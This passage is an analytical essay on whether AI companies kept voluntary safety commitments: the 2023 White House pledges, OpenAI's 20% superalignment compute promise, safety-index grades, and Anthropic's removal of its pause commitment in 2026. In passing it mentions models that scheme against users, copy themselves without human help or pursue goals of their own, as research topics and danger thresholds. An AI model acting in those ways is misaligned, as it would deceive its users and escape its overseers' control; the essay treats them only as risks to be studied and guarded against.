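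Evidence about copying covers only the benefits. Amodei originally aimed to make the total risk from AI lower than it would have been without Anthropic, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Estimates of the harm vary enormously. One LessWrong commenter guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the most powerful systems would arrive five to ten years later, but we can't tell from a guess about three companies how much one of them contributes. Honest people can disagree about this for a long time, which is a reason for defenders to be less sure that the record has validated anything.

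Amodei does name one condition for stopping. He believes AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". To hold the company to this, outsiders would need to know beforehand which findings would change that belief. An otherwise fairly sympathetic commenter on Samin's post expected the evidence of danger to be ambiguous and Anthropic's leaders to keep building despite it, and said this had nothing to do with whether they were honest.

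## The 2023 White House commitments and OpenAI's computing pledge

Outsiders can check some promises more easily than Amodei's promise to stop. In July 2023 several labs made commitments to the White House, and OpenAI separately pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very powerful AI. Researchers and journalists later tried to find out whether the labs had kept these promises.

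### What the companies promised the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In a three-page document, they promised to do eight things:

1. Search their models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them, a practice known as red-teaming, and have outsiders do so too.
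2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, for example by paying rewards.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks.
6. Report publicly what their models can and can't do and what they are suitable for.
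7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI to work on major problems such as cancer and climate change.

No law enforced these promises, and the White House set up no system for monitoring them. The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available, so on a strict reading, a company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 had promised nothing about them. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model at the time.

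### From a promise to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Leaks and press reports did not count, so that each company controlled its own score.

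Two of them scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the White House's wording evidently left a lot of room for interpretation.

One indicator comes from the seventh commitment, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. Google and Inflection, a smaller chatbot developer, passed. Both described safety reviews as part of preparing a launch and said their teams could use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, got zero, which lowered each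 company's overall score by 3.3 percentage points.

OpenAI scored zero because the researchers found no company document showing that its team had power, but the team may have had it anyway. Inflection got its point because its documents still described an empowered team, which does not show that the team had power at the cut-off date. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff nine months earlier, in March 2024.

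### What the scores are worth

The mean score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and only Anthropic said it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Companies have a legitimate reason to say little about their defences, since a full description would help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

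Some of the high scores are weak evidence of good faith. The companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and related measures, but many of them got full marks because they made no audio or image models. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but a company would do that to advertise its models whether or not it was acting in good faith, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

A high score does not show that the promise changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%, though both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. The researchers suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the first group's ordinary business. If so, some of what looks like promise-keeping would have happened anyway.

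The score measures only the conduct a company has disclosed, and it can't measure motive. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep several of the others without disclosing it and score zero on them. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

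OpenAI's 83.3% is therefore weak evidence that it took the list seriously. A company with a large communications department could produce most of the same documents without caring about safety. The low scores are also weak evidence of bad faith, since a sincere company may not have written down what it was doing.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's own pledge looked much harder to fake. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control a future AI system smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI said nobody yet knew how to do this and that failure could mean human extinction. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" ("compute" means computing power). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

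Both left in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about six people who knew the team's work all said it had never received close to 20%. By their accounts, the team had drawn on the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reassessments. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

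In an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share of OpenAI's compute at between 1% and 2%. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

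### Three missing details

Judging by these reports, the team very likely got much less than its members expected. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because OpenAI didn't specify a baseline, a schedule or who would check that it complied.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team would have received 20 units a year on the first reading, 5 a year on the second, and only 1 or 2 in its first year on the third. Nobody could have called the promise broken on the third reading before July 2027, more than three years after OpenAI disbanded the team.

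The baseline is also unclear, because outsiders didn't know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, or whether that included chips it had ordered but not received. OpenAI's total then grew. If it rose from 100 units to 1,000, 2% of the new total would be 20 units, the full amount OpenAI had promised. The *New Yorker*'s 1% to 2% is a share of the company's compute, so we can't compare it directly with the 20%. But Kahn's sources did use the July 2023 baseline, and a tenfold rise during the team's ten months seems unlikely, so the shortfall was probably real and large.

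No auditor or other outsider had a right to see the figures. The public learned about them only because current and former employees talked to journalists anonymously, some because they feared for their jobs or shares.

The pledge also left open what counted as part of the effort. In August 2024 Altman restated it as at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety work across the whole company. This version was no longer limited to compute secured by July 2023, but it could also count more kinds of work, such as filtering a chatbot's answers, which any company selling a chatbot has to do. OpenAI has published no figures that would let an outsider check either version.

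### What the shortfall says about OpenAI's motives

OpenAI may have meant the pledge when it made it. Sutskever was on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Kahn's sources said the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips, and five of them said its difficulties grew worse after the board crisis. That would fit a sincere pledge that lost its sponsor, but one source disagreed and said the shortages had been there from the start.

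The other explanation is that OpenAI's leaders wanted the benefits of the announcement and never expected to provide the computing power. According to the *New Yorker* passages that thezvi quotes, Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic. If the leaders knew that in July 2023, they made the promise in bad faith. But Murati may have been speaking with hindsight, and an organisation can announce a number that nobody has checked against the budget.

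Disbanding the team is weaker evidence than it looks. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, relays OpenAI's explanation that it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them isolated. Safety researchers may have more influence when they work alongside the people building the models. Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The change also made the promised share of compute harder to trace.

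The shortfall alone doesn't establish whether OpenAI acted in good faith either. Chips were scarce and customers were waiting, so even a sincere lab might have been unable to spare the promised 20%. But it would probably have told the team and the public, named a smaller figure and explained the change. An insincere lab would have had good reason to leave the original figure uncorrected. OpenAI's silence while it turned down the team's requests is therefore stronger evidence of bad faith than the shortfall itself.

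### What labs disclose about safety resources now

Labs still publish little that would help anyone check such a pledge. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, surveyed nine AI companies and published the answers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute asked how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Of the five companies that replied, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", and it described their work as immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without saying how many people were in them. The institute did not ask about computing power.

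A list of teams doesn't show how much effort a lab puts into safety. Tech Brew repeats a *New Yorker* anecdote about an OpenAI representative who seemed confused when asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, and answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative's confusion proves little, since OpenAI's list includes work on models that scheme against their users. If OpenAI published staff numbers and budgets, readers wouldn't have to interpret remarks like this.

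Pledges of money may be easier to track. OpenAI told the institute that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. In March 2026 the foundation pledged to invest at least the first $1 billion within twelve months. This pledge has an amount and a deadline, and American charities must file public tax returns that list their grants. But it sets no amount for resilience, so the foundation could meet it while spending most of the money on curing diseases.

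### Grading the labs

The survey is one part of the index. A panel of seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, who coauthored the standard textbook on AI, reads evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Each expert grades the companies in the areas they know, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the areas. The newest edition, from July 2026, uses evidence up to 3 June. The last column gives each company's own description of its safety framework, the document describing how it will manage severe risks.

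| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Company's report on its safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | fully implemented |
| Meta | D | D+ | substantially implemented |
| Z.ai | D | D− | none published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | no reply |
| xAI | D | F | no reply |
| DeepSeek | D | F | no reply |
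| Mistral | not graded | F | no reply |

The Future of Life Institute's grades cover more than promises, but they share some of the weaknesses of Wang and colleagues' scores. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Small changes in the grades between editions deserve little attention, because the institute added one expert and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

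Some of the indicators measure a company's views on strategy more than its good faith. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A lab could take the danger seriously and still think such a ban would fail. A critic who wants to use the grades as evidence of insincerity should first set aside indicators like this one.

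The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to stated danger limits. Anthropic made the earliest of these pledges and removed it in 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

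### The Seoul commitments

The safety frameworks in the table go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. A few others joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, defining which risks would be intolerable and explaining how it would keep its models' risks below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't do so.

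The first part calls for a document by a deadline, so anyone can check it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks. By its own account, Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had none in 2026, more than a year after the deadline. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

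A published framework may not restrain anyone. The institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. Frameworks across the industry often lack measurable thresholds and independent audits, which makes the promise not to release an intolerably dangerous model very hard to check.

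The companies' own reports don't resolve this. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented everything required by its policy "and the risks we have detected", which leaves the company to judge what was required. OpenAI answered "implementation in progress", which sounds worse but may only be more candid. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented" but didn't name what was still missing, although companies choosing that option were asked to.

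Narrow questions worked better. The institute asked whether each company had released the same version of its latest model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind admitted that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and hadn't mentioned them in the summary published with the model. The changes may well have been harmless, but a company that promises transparency should disclose them without being asked.

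A lab that published a safety framework in 2023 or 2024 did so when no law required it. By 2026, rules in the European Union and several American states were pushing large developers to publish one, so a new or fuller framework is now much weaker evidence of good faith.

### Does punishing broken promises reward vague ones?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who kept a public record of labs' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, has pointed out a drawback of this checking. Critics can shame a company for breaking a promise only if the promise was specific, so a company that said nothing, or promised only to act responsibly, avoids this criticism. If critics concentrate on broken promises, sensible companies will learn to make fewer and vaguer ones, and outsiders will know less.

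How much a broken promise should count against a lab depends on which labs make such promises. Suppose there are 100 sincere labs and 100 insincere ones. Half of the sincere labs make a definite promise about safety spending, and 40 of those 50 keep it. Only 25 of the insincere labs make the promise, because they expect trouble if they break it, and 10 of them keep it. Sincere labs then make up 80% of those that kept the promise (40 of 50), 40% of those that broke it (10 of 25), and 40% of those that never made it (50 of 125). Although only the broken promises will be reported in the press, on these invented figures an observer should think no worse of a lab that broke its promise than of one that never made any.

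The result changes if insincere labs don't expect anyone to check. Suppose they make the promise as often as sincere labs do, and still keep it 40% of the time. Then 30 insincere labs and 10 sincere ones break their promise, so only 25% of the promise-breakers are sincere, compared with 50% of the labs that stayed silent. Stein-Perlman's point is therefore strongest when companies already fear exposure. If critics responded to it by being lenient about broken promises, insincere companies would stop fearing exposure, and making a definite promise would no longer be evidence of sincerity.

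A broken promise can also do harm that making no promise wouldn't. OpenAI's 20% pledge immediately brought it publicity and helped it keep researchers. thezvi is especially angry when someone volunteers a promise, other people act on it, and the promiser later dismisses it as unrealistic. A researcher who turned down another job because of the pledge lost an opportunity that no later explanation could restore. It is fair to blame OpenAI for this even if its leaders were sincere in 2023.

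Critics can reduce the perverse incentive without excusing every broken promise. They can count the absence of a promise as a failure too, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored missing evidence as zero, whatever the reason it was missing. They can also judge a company less harshly if it announces beforehand that it can't meet a target, explains why and offers a replacement than if its shortfall emerges through anonymous sources. This leniency needs a limit, because otherwise a company could revise each promise shortly before it became expensive to keep.

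Better wording would also help. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. OpenAI could have promised its team a stated number of chip-hours each quarter and published the amount delivered. The lack of an auditor may be the easiest problem to fix. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to a lab's chip allocations could check a pledge like OpenAI's without relying on anonymous employees.

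## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal in 2026

OpenAI's computing pledge left out almost everything an outsider would need to check it. Two months later, Anthropic published a commitment of more than twenty pages that set out what would trigger it, what the company would then do and who could amend it. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the central part, a promise to stop building more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready.

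### How the 2023 policy worked

The Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could do something dangerous, Anthropic would apply stated safeguards, or pause until it could apply them. Anthropic (2023) arranged these commitments in AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the American government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as chess programs. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, which might give information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

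Each level required one set of safeguards for training and storing a model, mostly security against theft, and another for letting people use it. Anthropic could let people use an ASL-3 model only if experts had spent many hours trying to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and whenever a model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power, grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if the danger began at 60 units, the warning should come at 10. A model with 9 units would not trigger it, but the next test would come by the time the model reached 36 units, which is above the warning level and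 still well below 60.

If the warning came before the security measures were in place, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the test was right, training could not resume until the measures were ready. If a model had already passed the next level, the company would lock away its weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic summarised all this in bold type as a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It called its most immediate commitments "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the measures and described the pause as perhaps their most notable aspect.

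Anthropic could change the policy, but the board had to approve any amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, and the company had to publish the amendment before acting on it. "We expect most updates to this process to be incremental", Anthropic wrote, giving the example of a new safety level. It foresaw a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' models being just as dangerous "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk.

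### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It added a threshold for models that could do the work of AI researchers but loosened other requirements. It required regular tests every six months instead of every three, dropped the fixed safety margin, and made a model's ability to copy itself a trigger for further study instead of automatic safeguards.

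Anthropic also widened the exception for emergencies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered something like a rogue state on the brink of catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other leading developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the American government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that after this change all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

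Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March the company dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. In May, the same month it began applying ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by what it called sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people tricking a model into helping them. That may be correct, but narrowing a requirement just as it takes effect deserves some suspicion. Both revisions kept the promise to pause training if security lagged.

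### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The company kept its existing safeguards but withdrew its general promise to pause. It now recommends its most demanding safeguards, such as security that can stop government-backed thieves, to the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

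Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in the accompanying announcement. First, its tests had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The company added that it could have kept the old structure by defining those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

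Several new measures took the place of the old promise:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, such as finding new ways to protect models from the best-equipped attackers. Anthropic will grade its own progress and calls the goals "not hard commitments".
- A Risk Report every three to six months covers all public models and the riskiest internal ones. It has to explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the explanation relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report.
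- Outside experts must review a Risk Report, but only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. A highly capable model is one that could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
- A set of commitments depends on what competitors do.

The last item contains all that remains of the promise to delay.

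| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Yes, until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case of this kind | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
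| A competitor is close and careless, or the evidence is unclear | No |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| The model is not highly capable | No |

One careless competitor near the frontier is therefore enough to release Anthropic from any promised delay. If xAI counts as such a competitor, its F in the Future of Life Institute's index suggests that the second situation is unlikely. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax, but now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it is clearly ahead. They also find it unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

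Anthropic revised the policy three more times by July 2026, but none of the revisions restored the promise to pause. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 2 April, added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the commitments do not cover. This is better than saying nothing, but it commits Anthropic only to considering a pause. The same version defined the highly capable level more carefully. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a comparable cost, or if AI doing AI research appears to have doubled the pace of progress. Version 3.2, from 29 April, did more to limit the company's discretion. According to Anthropic's list of updates, the trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of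 chemical and biological weapons.

### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's responsible scaling policy bound it as Odysseus was bound to the mast. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes his account. Habryka had been asking about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities, which he thought the company had violated. By his account, employees denied violating it and pointed to the scaling policy as the explicit commitment he should hold them to. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from government hackers. Habryka thinks a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

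Habryka also cites a written example from 2023, when someone complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence in bold type and called the complaint lazy. After the 2026 rewrite, Hubinger said he had only been defending the clarity of the conditions and had not claimed that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, agreed that Habryka was taking the comment out of context. Habryka answered that the policy had left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still want to pause when the time came.

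Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In 2023, before joining Anthropic, he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies. He says he always saw the first one as a draft that might change beyond recognition. He hoped companies would try out safeguards that governments would then require, and that the policies would meanwhile push companies to work harder on safety. A voluntary pause was never a major part of the plan. He also points out that METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, provided they said openly that their own work was no longer safe.

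This is good evidence of what Karnofsky meant, and Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic meant. The company could have copied METR's escape clause in 2023, but it wrote a much narrower one and added the footnote about other companies' models. Karnofsky wishes the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

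Karnofsky also argues that the old promise was doing harm. Anthropic's leaders thought that its models might well reach the next danger thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have security against government hackers ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business so severely that it amounted to a pause. He thought it would be a mistake for one company to do this alone. The promise also gave staff who wrote about risk a reason to conclude that each model was still below the threshold, because any other conclusion would have had drastic consequences for the company.

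Hubinger now thinks people should put less faith in the original plan, because it depended on governments turning company policies into law, which he considers extremely unlikely. The new version relies on transparency instead. The route through regulation may not have closed, however. Anthropic counts the rules on safety frameworks in California, New York and the European Union as a success of its policy. One critic of the rewrite noted that the EU's code of practice even asks companies to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. It is easier to defend Karnofsky's narrower claim that no government has come close to requiring the expensive safeguards, or the pause, that the old policy described.

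### Breaking a promise and revising one

Hatfield-Dodds distinguished between violating a policy and updating it. Under that distinction, Anthropic updated its promise to pause rather than violating it. Its board approved the change, the company published it, and no model had yet required a pause.

But a promise to other people is more than a private rule. If I promise to drive you to hospital on Friday, I can't release myself by telling you on Thursday that I have changed my plans. Telling you on Thursday is much better than not turning up, because you can look for another lift, but you could still fairly complain, especially if you had turned down other offers. I might have avoided the complaint by saying at the start that I would come only if nothing else came up, though you would then have relied on me less.

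Anthropic said from the start that the policy could change, which weakens the complaint that it broke a promise. How much weaker the complaint is depends on what kind of change people had been led to expect. The company had described most future changes as incremental, but this one removed what it had called the policy's most notable aspect. The reasons for the change also matter. Anthropic learned after 2023 that the tests were ambiguous and the political climate was hostile. But it already knew that less careful companies might go ahead, because the first version of the policy had discussed that danger and declined to treat it as a general excuse. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are not pausing, because a company gives up little by stopping when everyone else has stopped too.

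Anthropic may still have been right to drop the promise. Williams and Freund consider two other options. Anthropic could have paused when the time came and fallen behind, or kept the promise in the text and used the escape clause when the promise became inconvenient. The second would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer the open change, and most critics don't really disagree. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but says the company should never have published it and should answer for doing so. thezvi thanks the company for announcing the change in advance but still holds that it broke promises people had relied on.

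### Insincere, abandoned or misunderstood

One explanation is that Anthropic's leaders never meant to pause. They would have made the promise to attract worried researchers, quiet critics and discourage regulation, and kept it only while it required no sacrifice. This explanation predicts private messages from 2023 that treat the pause as a formality, no financial preparation for one, and little spending on safeguards even when the policy called for them. No such messages have come to light. The record contradicts the last prediction, because Anthropic built and applied the ASL-3 safeguards before it was sure that its models had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable, so an insincere company might have paid it to protect its reputation. A budget from 2023 or 2024 that set money aside for a pause would be much better evidence of sincerity.

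A second possibility is that the leaders meant the promise and gave it up under pressure. If so, we would expect staff to have taken the pause seriously at first, and the company to have loosened its terms as the thresholds came closer and explained the change by pointing to competitors. Most of this happened. Hubinger once predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on it, which had fallen to about 0% by April 2026. The exception for rivals' behaviour grew from one version to the next. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas wrote that reading drafts of the new version made him feel "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first, even though he thought the new one was better.

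If outsiders had simply misunderstood the policy, Anthropic's staff would probably have corrected them all along, and early statements would have contained the same warnings as later ones. Karnofsky's early statements contained those warnings, but the company's statements to the public and to the British government did not. If Habryka's account is accurate, many employees also encouraged the stronger interpretation. Williams, Freund and Thomas agree that Anthropic failed to correct this interpretation. Thomas includes himself among the employees who overstated the commitment and says this showed "pretty poor judgement and merits criticism".

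Different people at Anthropic probably believed different things, so no single explanation need cover all of them. For the company as a whole, the public record best fits a sincere promise that its leaders later abandoned. But that record includes almost nothing from inside the company in 2023, and private documents could easily change this conclusion. Critics often quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, who said that when AI companies promise to do something expensive for safety later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". His statement can't settle whether Anthropic's promise was sincere, because an insincere company and a sincere one under pressure would both renege.

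Anthropic has not admitted to breaking a promise. Kaplan denied that there had been "any kind of U-turn", and the announcement presented the policy as one that Anthropic had always planned to change. These denials are weak evidence of insincerity, since lawyers and press officers at honest companies also discourage admissions of fault. But they make it harder for outsiders to predict how the company will treat its next commitment.

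### What the change says about good faith

Anthropic's openness counts in its favour. An insincere company could have left the promise in place and made sure that no model ever triggered it, which would have been easy with tests as ambiguous as Anthropic's. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for AI research, while admitting that this possibility was "increasingly difficult" to rule out. It could have gone on making such judgements for some time. Instead it dropped the promise openly and attracted headlines about a safety company abandoning its central pledge.

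Anthropic deserves only modest credit for removing the promise openly. The policy required the company to publish any change, and California's new law made it riskier to publish a safety framework and then ignore it. Many employees had also taken the promise seriously, and some might have reported the company if it had quietly evaded it.

The timing counts against Anthropic, although a pause was not imminent. Crossing the research threshold would have obliged the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, which is far less demanding than a pause. The ruinous requirements applied at the next levels up, and Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching them. It had kept the commitments it could manage, then withdrew the one it expected to be unable to meet. An insincere company would almost certainly do this, but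 a sincere one might too if it concluded that pausing unilaterally would make the world less safe.

Rough figures show how these two points compare. Suppose a sincere lab in Anthropic's position had a 50% chance of escaping the promise in some way, and an insincere lab had a 90% chance. Suppose also that a sincere lab that escaped it had an 80% chance of doing so openly, and an insincere one had a 50% chance. The likelihood ratios in favor of sincerity are then about 0.56 for escaping the promise and 1.6 for doing so openly, and their product is 0.89. An observer who began 50% confident that Anthropic was sincere would end at 47%. Other people will choose other figures, but anyone who finds the episode decisive in either direction has to explain why one of these numbers should be very different.

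The delay in telling the public is harder to excuse. Thomas says that staff could read discussions of something like the new policy from January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it the next month. Yet Anthropic published two revisions that spring that kept the promise to pause, and the public learned of its removal only on the day it took effect. The change was still a proposal until the board approved it shortly before publication, but Anthropic could have said in 2025 that it was reconsidering the pause. People deciding whether to work for the company or press for stricter laws would have wanted to know. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked whether the policy had helped Anthropic recruit people worried about safety. Thomas replied that it had played some role, and declined to discuss whether it had also helped with investors.

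A company that drops a promise because of competition should also be demanding rules that bind its competitors. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less of this than its own argument implied, although Amodei did call for pacing later in 2026. Williams and Freund also name undemanding commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for the goals in its roadmap, or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability. A company that gave up the pause only because it was too great a burden to bear alone would have had little reason to leave these out.

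Anthropic's motives for removing the promise matter less than the removal itself to anyone deciding whether to rely on its next one. thezvi now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent and expects the company to release its models almost regardless of which safeguards are ready. Unlike many critics, thezvi has said that an extended pause that significantly hurts the company would refute this prediction, and has promised to admit the mistake publicly if one happens. Karnofsky has written down the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, but he has kept the document private.

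## Withheld models and refused revenue

A lab that has turned down revenue for safety reasons has done more than make a promise. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite occasions when they say they put safety ahead of revenue. To judge each case, outsiders need to know how much the lab gave up and whether a lab that cared only about money would have done the same.

### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

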